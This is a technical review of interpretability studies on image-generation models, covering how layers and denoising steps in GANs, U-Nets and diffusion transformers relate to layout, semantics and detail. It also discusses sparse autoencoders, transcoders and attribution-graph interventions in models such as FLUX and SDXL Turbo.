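This is strong evidence that different layers control different properties, but much weaker evidence of a sequence of computations, because the part of the vector that each layer receives doesn't depend on the earlier layers. The test isn't possible in ProgressiveGAN, an older design where the vector enters only at the first layer.

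The architecture also imposes part of the order. At the 4×4 stage, each position corresponds to a 64×64-pixel region of the final image, so changes there affect the layout. By the 256×256 stage, too few layers remain to move a wall. Yang and colleagues found that attributes also respond best to the later layers of BigGAN, but BigGAN enlarges its grid in a similar way. The architecture explains less clearly why the choice between a sofa and a bed should come before the choice between wood and cloth, so training may account for that part of the order.

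### Simple and complex concepts in text encoders

Text-to-image systems also have layers in the language model that encodes the prompt. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, generated pictures from these layers. They took an intermediate layer's output, applied the encoder's final normalisation and gave the result to the image generator in place of the finished encoding. People and a vision-language model then judged what the pictures showed.

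In the T5 encoder of the image generator DeepFloyd, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16 of about 24, objects with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between layers 20 and 24. Early layers often produced both objects without the right relation between them. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, and only the final layer put the cake on a cloud. Prompts for rare animals first produced some animal, then an animal of the right broad kind, and finally the right species.

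Unlike with T5, the first meaningful picture of a rare animal from CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1, already closely resembled the final one. With pairs of coloured objects, T5 tended to produce both colours before both objects, while CLIP produced both objects first. For prompts with two nouns, T5 more often produced the noun higher in the grammatical structure first (in about 51% of cases, with many ties), and CLIP more often the first-mentioned noun (55% to 58%). In both encoders, simple concepts came before combinations.

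The selection of prompts probably exaggerates the gradual rise. The main results include only prompts for which every picture from the final layer was correct, so each profile has to end at 100%. About 80% of failures with simple prompts had a correct picture at some earlier layer before later layers spoiled it. The generator also learned to interpret only finished encodings, so a concept that seems to arrive at layer 16 may have been present earlier in a form the generator could not use.

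The text encoder finishes running before image generation starts, so the order in which concepts appear across its layers is evidence about how a language model combines words. The image layers could process the same concepts in any order.

### From U-Nets to transformers

Designers of diffusion transformers often assume that layout comes before detail, though nothing in the architecture forces this order. *Pixel-Perfect Depth with Semantics-Prompted Diffusion Transformers* (2025) uses large patches in the first half of the blocks and small ones in the second, and *Realiz3D* (2026) applies 3D control in the earlier layers and leaves realism to the deeper ones. Such designs are weak evidence for the assumption, since training can adapt a network to either order.

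Descriptions of the early blocks even contradict each other. *Pixel-Perfect Depth* reports that they encode global structure, but *LayerSync* (2025), which studied SiT-XL/2, reports local features there and global ones in the middle blocks. It also reports that linear-probe performance and CKA with DINOv2 peak before a final group of blocks that acts as a decoder. Mazur and colleagues report that features in FLUX become more abstract with depth.

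*Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) gives more direct support for a coarse-to-fine order. It adds a linear readout after each of 36 layers and trains every readout to match the final latent. Readouts from shallow layers show coarse structure, and those from deeper layers show fine detail. But the training minimises squared error, which produces a blurred average wherever a readout can't predict the latent precisely. Any network whose layers gradually approach the output could therefore look coarse-to-fine in this test.

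Another approach is to bypass one layer at a time and see how the image changes. Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stable Flow* for every layer of FLUX, using 64 prompts, and found no simple relation between a layer's position and its importance. Bypassing layer 0 produced pure noise, layer 18 changed the structure and identity of the subject, and layer 56 changed texture and fine detail. Those examples fit a coarse-to-fine order, but bypassing layer 5 or 52 hardly changed the image. Layer 18 is also the last one before FLUX merges its text and image streams, so its importance may reflect the architecture.

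In *FreeFlux*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked whether each attention layer in FLUX relies more on position or on content. They removed or shifted the position signal at one layer and compared the new picture with the original, using 50 prompts and five seeds for each. Layer 0 depended least on position and layer 2 depended most. Here too, dependence on position had no simple relation with depth.

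*TexTailor* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing for distinct peaks. Li and colleagues used 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations, and removed a block, disabled its text input or doubled that input. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, disabling the text input did more damage in earlier blocks than in late ones, which suggests that the prompt's main content enters early. But the effects across blocks were so similar for colour, shape and spatial relations that Li and colleagues chose one range of blocks for all three. If the network handled these properties one after another, the effects should have differed.

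Object identity may not have a single peak either. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) located about 270 attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) that most influence which object a 60-block transformer draws. The first ten blocks contained 89 of them, the last ten 85, and the forty blocks between only 96. The study describes the object as being set early, carried through the middle blocks and refined in the late ones. If the heads are spread evenly within each group, their average depth is block 30, in the part of the network where they are scarcest.

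The task also affects what changes at each depth. In *TReFT* (2025), a transformer turns a photograph of a horse into a zebra in one step. The outputs of the first 30 blocks change only slightly, and the animal begins to change in the last eight. The paper attributes this to the early blocks mainly extracting features from the photograph. An image translator starts from a finished picture, so it may not need to determine the object as early as a generator that starts from noise.

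### What the hill in a depth profile means

These studies compare blocks within finished models. Meng and colleagues instead changed how the model was trained. They used a backbone derived from DiT-XL/2 and SiT-XL/2, trained each version on ImageNet for 200,000 iterations and put the losses for different targets on a common scale. Besides the noise ε, the clean latent x₀ and the mixture u = ε − x₀, they tried a family of targets

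a(θ) = cos θ · ε − sin θ · x₀

At θ = 0° the target is pure noise, and at 90° it is the clean latent with its sign reversed. At 45° it is u multiplied by a constant.

Their main score uses the direct matching of object parts described earlier in the discussion of probes. Given a point in one photograph, such as a cat's left ear, the test finds the position in another photograph with the most similar activation. The match counts as correct if it is within a tenth of the image's size of the right position. Testing at a different noise level changed how high the score peaked but hardly changed the depth at which it peaked.

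#### Three phases

Meng and colleagues call the early blocks the preparation phase. In their account, the MLPs in these blocks extract the noise and the clean latent from the input and store them in separate directions of the residual stream. Removing what the MLPs add during this phase raised the prediction loss from 0.3852 to 0.4176 but improved the semantic score. Removing what attention adds raised the loss only to 0.3863.

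Removing the early MLPs' outputs did not damage the semantic representation, which suggests that it isn't built on what they compute. The network evidently needs this information for its final prediction, but until then the information interferes with direct comparisons of activations. Removing the outputs of the same number of layers in the next phase raised the loss to 0.4255 and lowered the semantic score. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether later stages depend on earlier ones. The semantic signal could still depend on the early blocks, because their attention outputs remained in place.

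The model forms a more abstract representation of the image during the rising phase. Linear regressions from each block predicted DINOv2's features best at roughly the depth where the semantic score peaked, but the clean latent became steadily easier to predict up to the output.

The semantic score falls in the descent phase. The popular explanation is that the representation becomes too fine-grained for the test, but Meng and colleagues argue that a major cause is the encoded prediction target, which the later blocks add to the residual stream on top of the semantic signal.

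The four coloured shapes from earlier show how this could work. Suppose a block outputs (0.5a, b), where a is colour and b is shape, so each image's nearest neighbour has the same shape. If the next block adds 2.5a to the first channel, the output becomes (3a, b), and the nearest neighbour has the same colour but a different shape. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour test for shape falls from 100% to 0%, although the shape channel hasn't changed and a linear probe can still recover shape perfectly.

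Three further tests support this explanation. The trained linear layer from the discussion of probes helped most in the later blocks. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary about equally in every direction, also recovered much of the semantic score after the peak. So did a linear map that moved each block's activations into the space of the peak block. Meng and colleagues accept that the level of detail may change as well.

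#### Changing the target

If the network prepares ingredients for its target, a target that mixes noise and image should need more preparation than a pure one. The results roughly followed this pattern, and the preparation phases were longest for mixed targets. Earlier work on pixel models is also consistent with this, as Liang and colleagues attributed unreadable categories to the need to carry noise through to the output.

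It is less clear whether each model relies mostly on the part of the early MLP outputs that its target requires. To test this, Meng and colleagues replaced either the noise part or the image part with random values. In the model that predicts the clean latent, with moderately clean inputs, the loss rose from 0.073 to 0.181 when they replaced the image part and to 0.183 when they replaced the noise part. With noisier inputs, the loss was higher when they replaced the image part (0.838) than the noise part (0.771). They conclude that both the target and the noise level of the input probably determine what the network prepares.

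Some combinations of prediction target and training emphasis almost flattened the semantic peak across layers. A model that predicts noise can do well on very noisy inputs by returning nearly what it received, so training that emphasises those inputs does little to make it form a semantic representation. As Meng and colleagues predicted, a model trained this way had a much lower peak. It also generated the worst pictures of the six versions they compared, with an FID of 82.7. But the model that predicts the clean latent also had a low peak under neutral training, and it had the best FID of the six, 60.6. All six were weak generators by current standards, but among them a strong semantic peak wasn't necessary for relatively good pictures, as one would expect if the peak is a by-product of training.

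#### Predicting where REPA works best

REPA, Yu and colleagues' training method, aligns one chosen block with DINOv2. Meng and colleagues noticed that the best block in the original work was near the end of the preparation phase, and used this to make a prediction for a new model with the target a(60°).

To find where the phase ends, they removed the directions that predict the clean latent from each early MLP output, while trying to leave the noise intact. Less of the clean latent remains when it separates more cleanly from the noise. They set the boundary just before the remaining R² drops below 0.1, which gave block 9 in this model.

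Aligning block 9 throughout training was nearly the best choice. The preparation phase also shortens during training, so one experiment moved the alignment to earlier blocks according to the phase's measured length: block 13 at first, block 11 from 30,000 iterations, block 10 from 40,000 and block 9 from 50,000. After 100,000 iterations, this schedule gave an FID of 11.4, compared with 12.3 for block 11 throughout and 13.4 for block 7. A schedule that moved from earlier to later blocks gave 12.3. The first schedule's average over training was block 10.5, which may explain why a fixed placement slightly deeper than block 9 worked better.

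A successful prediction made in advance is good evidence that the boundary corresponds to something real in the network. It is less specific evidence for the by-product account, because alignment might work equally well at a boundary between two stages of a coarse-to-fine hierarchy.

Meng and colleagues also name several limits. They studied DiT and SiT backbones, so the findings may not carry over to larger models such as FLUX. Noise and clean-image targets have asymmetrical effects, and they could not identify why, though they ruled out the scaling of the latent. Every probe has its own bias. Their main test also measures only one kind of semantic information, so it can't establish an order between, say, layout and colour.

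### Hierarchy, by-product or distributed representation

The coarse-to-fine reading is most convincing for StyleGAN and U-Nets, where changes in grid size encourage that order. For transformers, the prompt's early influence and the effect of late layers on texture give it some support. The coarse-to-fine reading doesn't explain why linear maps recover so much semantic information after the peak, or why colour, shape and spatial relations have such similar profiles in *TexTailor*.

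The by-product reading explains the hill better. A denoising network has to output a noise-like or image-like array, and its task doesn't reward keeping object categories easy to read in the last block. An image classifier is trained to output those categories, which may be why its probe scores keep rising to the end. A representation that is a by-product of training can still be useful. Removing the MLP outputs of the rising phase increased the prediction loss more than removing those of the preparation phase, so the middle blocks do contribute to the output.

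A third possibility is that generation is spread across so many layers that none carries out a complete stage. Schaerf (2025) argues for this in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, based on layer swaps in several diffusion models. Almost all the models had some layers that mainly affected structure, some that affected content and some that affected surface detail and colour, but the positions of these layers varied. The content layers came before the surface layers in most models, except in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the order was reversed. The most important layers were in the late contracting half of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, around the bottleneck and early expanding half of Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the expanding half of Kandinsky. No single layer determined the whole picture the way the random vector does in a GAN.

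The reversal in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a good reason to doubt that generating an image requires one particular order. The claim that no layer is complete needs qualifying, because in a transformer without long skip connections, the full residual stream after any block, together with the prompt and noise level, determines the rest of that pass. Everything the later blocks need is therefore present at every depth. The increments that blocks add, and the properties those increments affect, can still be distributed across depth.

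These readings can each be right about part of the network. Current evidence favours the by-product account for the hill and distributed work for the lack of separate peaks. Coarse-to-fine processing seems to be a tendency that varies between models. A more decisive experiment would train several copies of a transformer for each prediction target, then plot layout, category and colour across depth using both direct comparisons and linear probes. If the network has a real hierarchy, the three concepts should keep their order when the target changes. If the peaks are mainly by-products, they should move with the target and flatten under the linear probes. If the arrangement is largely arbitrary, the order should differ between copies that differ only in their starting weights.

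## Interventions on learned features and traced circuits

Researchers test whether a network uses a concept by editing its activations during generation and checking how the image changes. Probes and similarity scores can't show such use, because they change nothing in the network. The part of an activation that carries the concept may be left over from an earlier computation and unused by later layers.

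### Necessity, sufficiency and normal range

Suppose a layer has a "cat" feature, a direction in its activations that seems to represent cats. Removing the feature tests whether it is necessary. If the cat disappears from the picture, it depended on the feature. Adding the feature tests whether it is sufficient to make a cat appear where there would otherwise be none.

Removing a feature and adding it can lead to different conclusions about whether the network uses it. Suppose two channels encode colour, and later layers make an object red when either channel signals red. Removing one channel then changes nothing, although the network uses both, while adding red to one channel is enough to turn a blue object red. If the later layers instead require both channels to signal red, removing either one eliminates the red, and adding red to only one has no effect. When removing a feature has no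 effect, this is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores it, unless researchers have also removed whatever could substitute for it.

A successful intervention can mislead too, because it may push activations outside their normal range. In the earlier four-image example, the colour channel only holds 3 or −3. Training has shaped how later layers respond to those values, but not to 180. Even setting the channel to 0, a common way to remove a concept, gives a value that none of the four images produces. Copying activations from a second generation is safer because the network has produced each value before, although the combination may be new. Trying several intervention strengths also helps.

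This kind of experiment on image generators goes back to *GAN Dissection* (2018), in which Bau, Zhu and colleagues matched individual neurons of a GAN with concepts and then manipulated those neurons. The matching required segmentation maps, which mark where each concept appears in an image, so the method could only find concepts that someone had already labelled. Probe-based edits, such as those Chen and colleagues used to move objects in Stable Diffusion, are also limited to labelled concepts.

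### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features first, and researchers name them afterwards. The method assumes that a network represents more concepts than it has channels, but that any one part of an image involves only a few of those concepts. Suppose a layer has two channels and represents three concepts, fur, glass and wood, as directions 120 degrees apart. At least one channel must respond to several concepts, so the channels are hard to interpret one by one. But if only one concept is present at a time, the activation points along that concept's direction, and its length shows how strongly the concept is present.

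An SAE learns such directions from a large collection of activations. For an activation h, it computes

s = TopK(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s_m f_m

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the features f and the other weights to make ĥ as close as possible to h. Researchers then look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and try to say what they have in common. To intervene, they add a multiple of f to the activation, either everywhere or in a chosen part of the picture.

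Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, used 5,120 features to describe activations of 1,280 numbers. With k = 10, their SAEs explained 59% to 74% of the variance, depending on the block. The unexplained variance may contain concepts that the network uses.

Like CKA, an SAE gives priority to directions with high variance, because ignoring a direction with little variance adds little to the reconstruction error. Take the layer (3a, b), where a is colour and b is shape. An SAE with two features and k = 1 does best by learning "red" and "blue" and ignoring shape, which loses only 10% of the variance. With four features and k = 2, it can represent a red circle as "red" plus "circle", or it can give each of the four images its own feature. Both solutions have zero error, so the training objective doesn't favour the one a person would find more natural.

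### What is still open to change at each denoising step

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used SAEs to follow Stable Diffusion 1.4 through 50 denoising steps. They trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last steps on what three U-Net blocks add to the residual stream. To name the features, they generated 40,000 pictures and used ready-made vision models to outline and label the objects. A feature received an object's name if the region where it was active overlapped sufficiently with the object's outline. They measured overlap with the intersection over union,

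IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

and required a value above 0.5.

The researchers then used the named features to predict where each object in a prompt would appear. On 5,000 new prompts, features from the bottleneck at the first step gave a mean IoU of about 0.26, although the model's estimate of the finished picture still showed nothing recognisable. Accuracy rose until about halfway through generation and then levelled off.

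An IoU of 0.26 is hard to judge without simple baselines like those suggested earlier for Chen and colleagues' probes. For example, if an object fills a quarter of the picture, marking the whole picture as the object would score 0.25. The bottleneck also has only 8×8 positions, which limits how precise any prediction can be.

The interventions give better evidence about when the model determines the layout. In one test, Tinaz and colleagues took ten objects, such as a dog, a car and a banana, and strengthened each object's features in one quadrant of the picture while suppressing them elsewhere. Another model then located the object in the finished picture. In a second test, they added features associated with cartoons, beaches or paintings at every position, and counted an edit as successful if it made the picture more similar to the target concept, as measured by CLIP.

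| Stage of denoising | Object in the chosen quadrant (chance: 25%) | Style edits that raised similarity | Average gain in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (first 40% of the process) | 80% | 69% | 0.007 |
| Middle (next 40%) | 35% | 93% | 0.021 |
| Final (last 20%) | 23% | 78% | 0.006 |

Early style edits changed the composition without consistently producing the style, and late ones altered only small textural details. Tinaz and colleagues conclude that edits can change composition in the early stage, style in the middle stage, and only texture in the late stage. The success rates for style exaggerate the effect of early and late edits because any increase in similarity counts as a success, and a random change might produce one about half the time. The average gains in similarity show the advantage of the middle stage more clearly.

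The layout percentages are not fully comparable across stages, because the researchers used a strength setting of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, and the final stage was only half as long as the others. A stronger edit might have moved more objects in the middle stage, although the edits they tried already distorted the picture there. For the cartoon style, they varied the strength at every stage, and the pattern held across a wide range of settings. The early layout edits perhaps needed such a high setting because skip connections carried unedited information past the bottleneck. The high setting also makes it more likely that the edits pushed activations outside their normal range.

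Separate SAEs for each step cannot show whether a feature at one step continues a feature from an earlier one. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* addresses this by training a single SAE on activations from the same position at six points during generation. Linear regression predicts each later activation from the previous one, and the SAE receives the first activation and the residuals. Without the regressions, much of the dictionary would describe content that carries over between steps.

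The resulting features are more specific in time. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 59% of them had at least three fifths of their squared change in a single transition, compared with 37% for an SAE trained on the raw activations. When the researchers switched the prompt partway through generation, they could identify when the switch happened from the few features that changed most. This is a useful check because they already knew the correct answer.

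### Specialised blocks in SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo can generate a picture in a single denoising step, in which case any order in its computation has to be an order across depth. Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on four of the eleven U-Net blocks through which the prompt enters. They chose the four with the greatest effect on the picture and suggest the following roles, in order of depth:

| Block | Part of the U-Net | Suggested role |
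|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Contracting half | Overall composition |
| mid.0 | Bottleneck | Abstract information, still poorly understood |
| up.0.0 | Expanding half | Local details |
| up.0.1 | Expanding half | Colour, texture and style |

Features in the two expanding blocks changed the picture mainly where they were active, while features in down.2.1 had much broader effects. All four blocks work on a 16×16 grid, so grid size can't explain the blocks' different roles. Their position might explain part of the pattern, since a change in an early block passes through more layers and has more chances to affect the whole scene.

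To measure the roles, the researchers built a benchmark from pairs of similar prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase with "bunny" in place of "pig". They generated both pictures from the same noise, outlined the two animals and identified the features that differed most between the outlined areas. They then generated the bunny again while adding the pig's features and subtracting the bunny's. This tests whether transferring features, with values taken from a real generation, is enough to change the picture.

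The benchmark covered nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 pairs for each. For a given amount of change to the original picture, SAE features brought the result closer to the new prompt than either individual neurons or transferring the full activations did. The exception was deleting an object, because the object often moved somewhere else instead of disappearing. Transferring the full activations was still highly effective, so controlling the picture does not require an SAE. The main advantage of an SAE is that it breaks the change into parts that researchers can inspect.

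Most of the features selected for changes of colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1, and most of those for other edits came from up.0.0. Few came from down.2.1, even though its features had dramatic effects when the researchers activated them by hand. The benchmark's design may explain this, because two pictures made from the same noise and nearly the same prompt often share a composition, so the features responsible for it won't stand out as different. The counts also measure only how often the ranking selected a block's features, not how much those features contributed to the edit.

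These results moderately support the view that blocks at different depths have different roles. They don't show that the later blocks build on the composition features, because the researchers didn't measure how changing a feature in down.2.1 affects the features in up.0.0 or up.0.1.

### Whether the features are interpretable

People can usually find something in common among the ten images that activate a feature most strongly, so researchers need a comparison. Surkov and colleagues sampled ten images from the top 5% for each feature and used CLIP to measure their average similarity. Random images scored 0.57, and images generated from the same prompt scored 0.89.

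| Block | SAE features | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Principal components of down.2.1 scored between 0.58 and 0.66. The SAE features therefore group images better than the obvious alternatives, but their advantage over neurons is small at the bottleneck. CLIP mostly measures how similar images are in content, so this test may score features that represent colour or position too low.

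The researchers also had GPT-4o write a caption for each feature in down.2.1, such as "Indoor plants and greenery". They then activated each feature while generating an image from an empty prompt. The similarity between the captions and the resulting images averaged 0.19, compared with 0.21 for images that naturally activated the features and 0.12 for random images. GPT-4o had not seen the images from the intervention, so this is good evidence that many features in this block produce roughly what their captions describe.

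The features did not always respond to prompts that matched their captions. When Surkov and colleagues ran the model on the 100 prompts closest to each feature's caption, the feature was active in 60% of the pictures on average, compared with 6% for random prompts. Some failures may come from inaccurate captions. Tinaz and colleagues also found features that respond only to a fixed corner or edge of the picture, regardless of what the picture shows. They suggest that an SAE may use such features to reduce its error when it can't find k meaningful ones.

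The largest of these comparisons, *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers that generate images in one step. It varied the layer, the type of SAE and the preparation of the activations. Some SAEs reconstructed the activations accurately but left much of their dictionary unused, or had many features active in too few images to interpret. Low reconstruction error alone therefore does not show that an SAE has found a broad set of concepts.

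Xu and colleagues also tested whether they could use a text query to find a feature that produces a requested change. For each feature, they collected 64 image patches from different pictures and summarised them with SigLIP 2, a model that represents images and text in the same space. They then chose the feature whose patches best matched a query such as "red dress". Subtracting the representation of "dress" from that of the query helps avoid features that respond to dresses of any colour.

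On 1,000 editing tasks, adding a single feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement from using a real target picture's activations. This figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the best strength for each task after seeing the results. They also used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the pictures, so an edit could score well by producing whatever SigLIP 2 associates with the query. In one example, doubling the strength brought the target region no closer to the query but nearly doubled the change elsewhere.

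Another control would be to train SAEs on a copy of the generator with random weights. If the copy's features were as easy to name as the trained generator's, the names would reflect the images and the labelling method more than anything the generator had learned.

### Tracing influence with transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network. If one SAE has a "stop sign" feature in block 5 and another has a "red" feature in block 10, they don't show how the first feature affects the second, because the signal passes through several MLPs on the way. A transcoder helps by taking an MLP's input and predicting its output as a sum of a few learned features.

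Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders on FLUX.1 schnell, one each for the image and text streams in the first 16 blocks. Each has 49,152 possible features, of which at most a few hundred are active for a typical token. The transcoders use them to build an attribution graph, a diagram of how earlier features contribute to a chosen one:

1. The researchers run the model on a prompt and record its activations at one denoising step.
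2. They replace each MLP with its transcoder and add back the transcoder's error, so that the output stays the same. They also hold the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalisation layers at their recorded values.
3. They choose a target feature at one position and compute how much each earlier feature contributes to its input.
4. They repeat this for the most influential of those earlier features, up to 1,000 times, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100 processor.
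5. They merge copies of the same feature at different positions and remove weak connections. For targets in the image stream, this reduces the median graph from 10,356 nodes to 310.

The second step makes the influences additive. If a source feature has activation z and direction f, its contribution to the target is

A = z · Σⱼ gⱼγⱼfⱼ

where γⱼ is the gate that multiplies channel j of the MLP's output, and gⱼ is the change in the target's input for each unit of change in that channel of the residual stream. Before the researchers remove anything, the contributions add up exactly to the target's input, apart from a constant:

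h = b + ΣA

The target is active if h is positive. The sum includes transcoder errors and the initial image and text tokens as separate sources.

#### Why a white stop sign comes out red

FLUX often ignores an unusual colour in a prompt, so "a white stop sign" produces a red one. Mazur and colleagues traced a feature in block 10 of the image stream that responds to red regions of any object. In its graph, text-stream features active on "stop sign" increased the red feature's input, while those for "white" reduced it.

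Suppose, using invented numbers, that the "stop sign" features contribute 9 to the red feature's input, the "white" features contribute −5, and everything else, including the constant, adds up to −1. The input is then 3, so the red feature is active. Without the "stop sign" features, the input would be −6 and the red feature would be inactive. The graph thus suggests suppressing the association between the object and its usual colour, an intervention that would not be apparent from the red feature alone.

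The researchers tested this on a stop sign, a ladybug and a pomegranate, with 30 pictures of each. Suppressing only the red feature produced the requested colour in fewer than half of the pictures. When they also suppressed three text features from the graph, the requested colour appeared in 26 to 30 of the 30 pictures for each prompt.

The second intervention changes four features instead of one, which alone might explain its success. Mazur and colleagues therefore compared several ways to choose the three additional features, using eight prompts and 30 pictures for each. An annotator judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced them.

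| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus the three most specific to the prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus the three most often active together with red | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage in colour over features that are often active together with red is too small to be statistically significant. Its main benefit was that it destroyed fewer objects, but when a vision-language model judged the same pictures, the gap was smaller and not significant. Of the roughly 33 objects the graph destroyed, 30 came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where every picture lost the strawberry. With only eight prompts, replacing one could noticeably change the comparison.

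Results on other models provide further evidence. On FLUX.1 dev, the graph's features produced the requested colour in 81.9% of the pictures that were originally red, compared with 62.7% for features often active together with red. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 65.7% and 41.4%. Only the vision-language model judged the pictures in these tests.

#### Other blind tests

Mazur and colleagues ran ten experiments with blind labels, covering 4,099 pairs of images. Three annotators judged five of the experiments, and one annotator judged the other five. The table shows some of the results.

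| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress text features for "cat" in the first two of four steps | Cat disappears in 72.2% of pictures | 0% when suppressed in the last two steps |
| Suppress features for the baseball context of a bat | Bat becomes a plain stick in 87.5% | 27.1% when suppressing features for the bat itself |
| Suppress "dog" features and a feature that holds back cats | Dog becomes a cat in 36.1% | 2.8% with "dog" features alone, 0% with the other feature alone |
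| Strengthen "right" and suppress "left" | Red object moves to the right in 85% | 39% when only suppressing "left" |
| Strengthen features for emptiness in "a room without a cat" | No cat in 12.5% | 8.75% without intervention |

The dog experiment shows why single interventions can miss part of a mechanism. Removing the dog leaves no reason for a cat to appear, and removing the feature that suppresses cats has no visible effect while the dog remains. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the combined intervention used different strengths from the single ones.

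The baseball result had a success rate of 87.5% when judged by the annotators but 37.5% when judged by the vision-language model, which often still labelled an object as a baseball bat where the annotators saw a stick. Both judges gave the same direction for every comparison in the ten experiments, but their disagreement about the bat is a reason not to rely on exact percentages.

Many of these edits push activations far outside their normal range. A strength of −80 multiplies a feature's activation by −80, although a transcoder feature can never be negative in ordinary use. For "left" and "right", a strength of 3 had almost no effect, 10 moved the object, and 30 made 59 of 80 pictures unrecognisable. The edit at strength 10 shows that these features can control position, since the object moved in the predicted direction and the reverse edit left the composition unchanged in 97.5% of pictures.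 The edit is weaker evidence about how much the features contribute during ordinary generation.

### From the prompt to the image

The graphs also show how the sources of influence change during generation. Mazur and colleagues traced 20 features of the image stream at each of FLUX.1 schnell's four denoising steps. Sources in the text stream accounted for 89.9% of the total attribution at the first step, counting positive and negative contributions alike, but only 5.4% at the last. Most of the change happened between the first and second steps, when the image stream's share rose from 10.1% to 71.4%.

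FLUX.1 dev showed nearly the same pattern at matching noise levels. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the image stream's share rose from 8.5% to only 63.9%, so the prompt kept a substantial direct influence for longer.

The experiment with cats supports the causal interpretation, since suppressing the text features worked only in the first two steps. However, the prompt can still matter when the text stream's share is small. By the later steps, the partly denoised image already contains much of what the prompt contributed earlier, and this appears in the graph as influence from the image.

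### Features at different depths

Mazur and colleagues compared features in blocks 6, 12 and 18 of FLUX.1 schnell, all in the part of the network that keeps image and text separate. In the image stream, block 6 had features for vertical edges, thin wires and red or white regions. Block 12 had features for bicycles, cat eyes, reflections, shadow edges and hands holding objects. Block 18 had features for the surface supporting a scene's objects, the right-hand outline of the main object, and urban landscapes.

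In the text stream, by contrast, features responded to particular phrases in block 6 and to broader groups such as personal names in block 12. By block 18, most of the features that Mazur and colleagues examined responded to tokens with little meaning, such as the marker for the end of the prompt. They suggest that most of the prompt's content has by then moved into the image stream.

This resembles the progression from simple to abstract features in image classifiers, but the evidence is fairly weak. The researchers examined 256 of the 49,152 features in each transcoder, chosen because they activated strongly and reasonably often. They interpreted these features by inspection, without the blind labels they used for the interventions. Their case studies also include features for red and blue in block 10, so simple properties also appear beyond the early blocks.

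The progression in FLUX, from edges and colours to composition, also differs from that in SDXL Turbo, where composition features appear in the earliest of the four blocks and colour features in the last. Part of the difference may come from what the studies measured. Mazur and colleagues described what activates a feature, whereas Surkov and colleagues relied largely on how a feature changes the picture. A block could respond to edges in the noisy input and still influence the layout of the output. The models also differ in architecture and prediction target, which can change where semantic information is easiest to read.

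### What the graphs leave out

Each graph explains only one feature, in one block at one denoising step. It shows where attention carried information but not why the model attended there, because the method holds the attention weights fixed. For targets in the image stream, the features in the final graph account for an average of only 46% of the input being explained. Another 30% comes from transcoder errors and features that the researchers did not trace further.

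The graphs cover only the first 16 of FLUX's 57 blocks. The other 41 still run when researchers test an intervention, so the final image depends on them too. A feature can therefore have the predicted effect for reasons the graph doesn't show.

Mazur and colleagues found their case studies through an exploratory search, in which they inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They chose them before knowing whether the intervention would work, which limits the bias. This selection still favours features with clear meanings and simple connections, so the results don't show how much of the network works this way.

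### How much ordered computation this confirms

The relevant finding in an attribution graph is which later features depend on which earlier ones. The direction of the arrows alone is not evidence that the network processes concepts in a meaningful order, because information within a single pass can only flow from earlier blocks to later ones.

The best evidence for this is a test that Mazur and colleagues ran on 86 graphs. They removed influential features one at a time from the original model and measured how much the other features in the graph changed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 for graphs with targets in the image stream and 0.55 for those with targets in the text stream. The graphs thus capture much of how features depend on each other, although individual predictions can be far off.

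The graph for a reflection feature in block 12 traced most of its input to a similar feature in block 11. Suppressing the earlier feature weakened or removed the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures, and the water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of those. Suppressing the later feature did so in 48 pictures but left the surface intact in only 18. Suppressing two other block 11 features, ranked as unimportant in the graph, had no effect. These results support the short pathway shown in the graph, but both features represent the same concept, so they don't show that the network computes one concept before another.

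The pathways may also vary between pictures generated from the same prompt. For "a red apple and a blue cup", strengthening some red features from the graph turned the cup red with three of five starting noises. With the other two, those features were absent from the graph, and the background turned red instead.

The evidence that models determine properties of a picture in a particular order is stronger across denoising steps than across network depth. Two intervention studies, using different models and methods, found that some properties can be changed in early steps but are fixed later. Across depth, studies confirm local chains of influence and some specialisation between blocks, but they disagree about whether composition is determined early or late.

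The two-way test described earlier for distance and lighting could also be run on Mazur and colleagues' shadow and object features. If FLUX computes objects before their shadows, removing early object features should weaken later shadow features much more than removing early shadow features weakens later object features.
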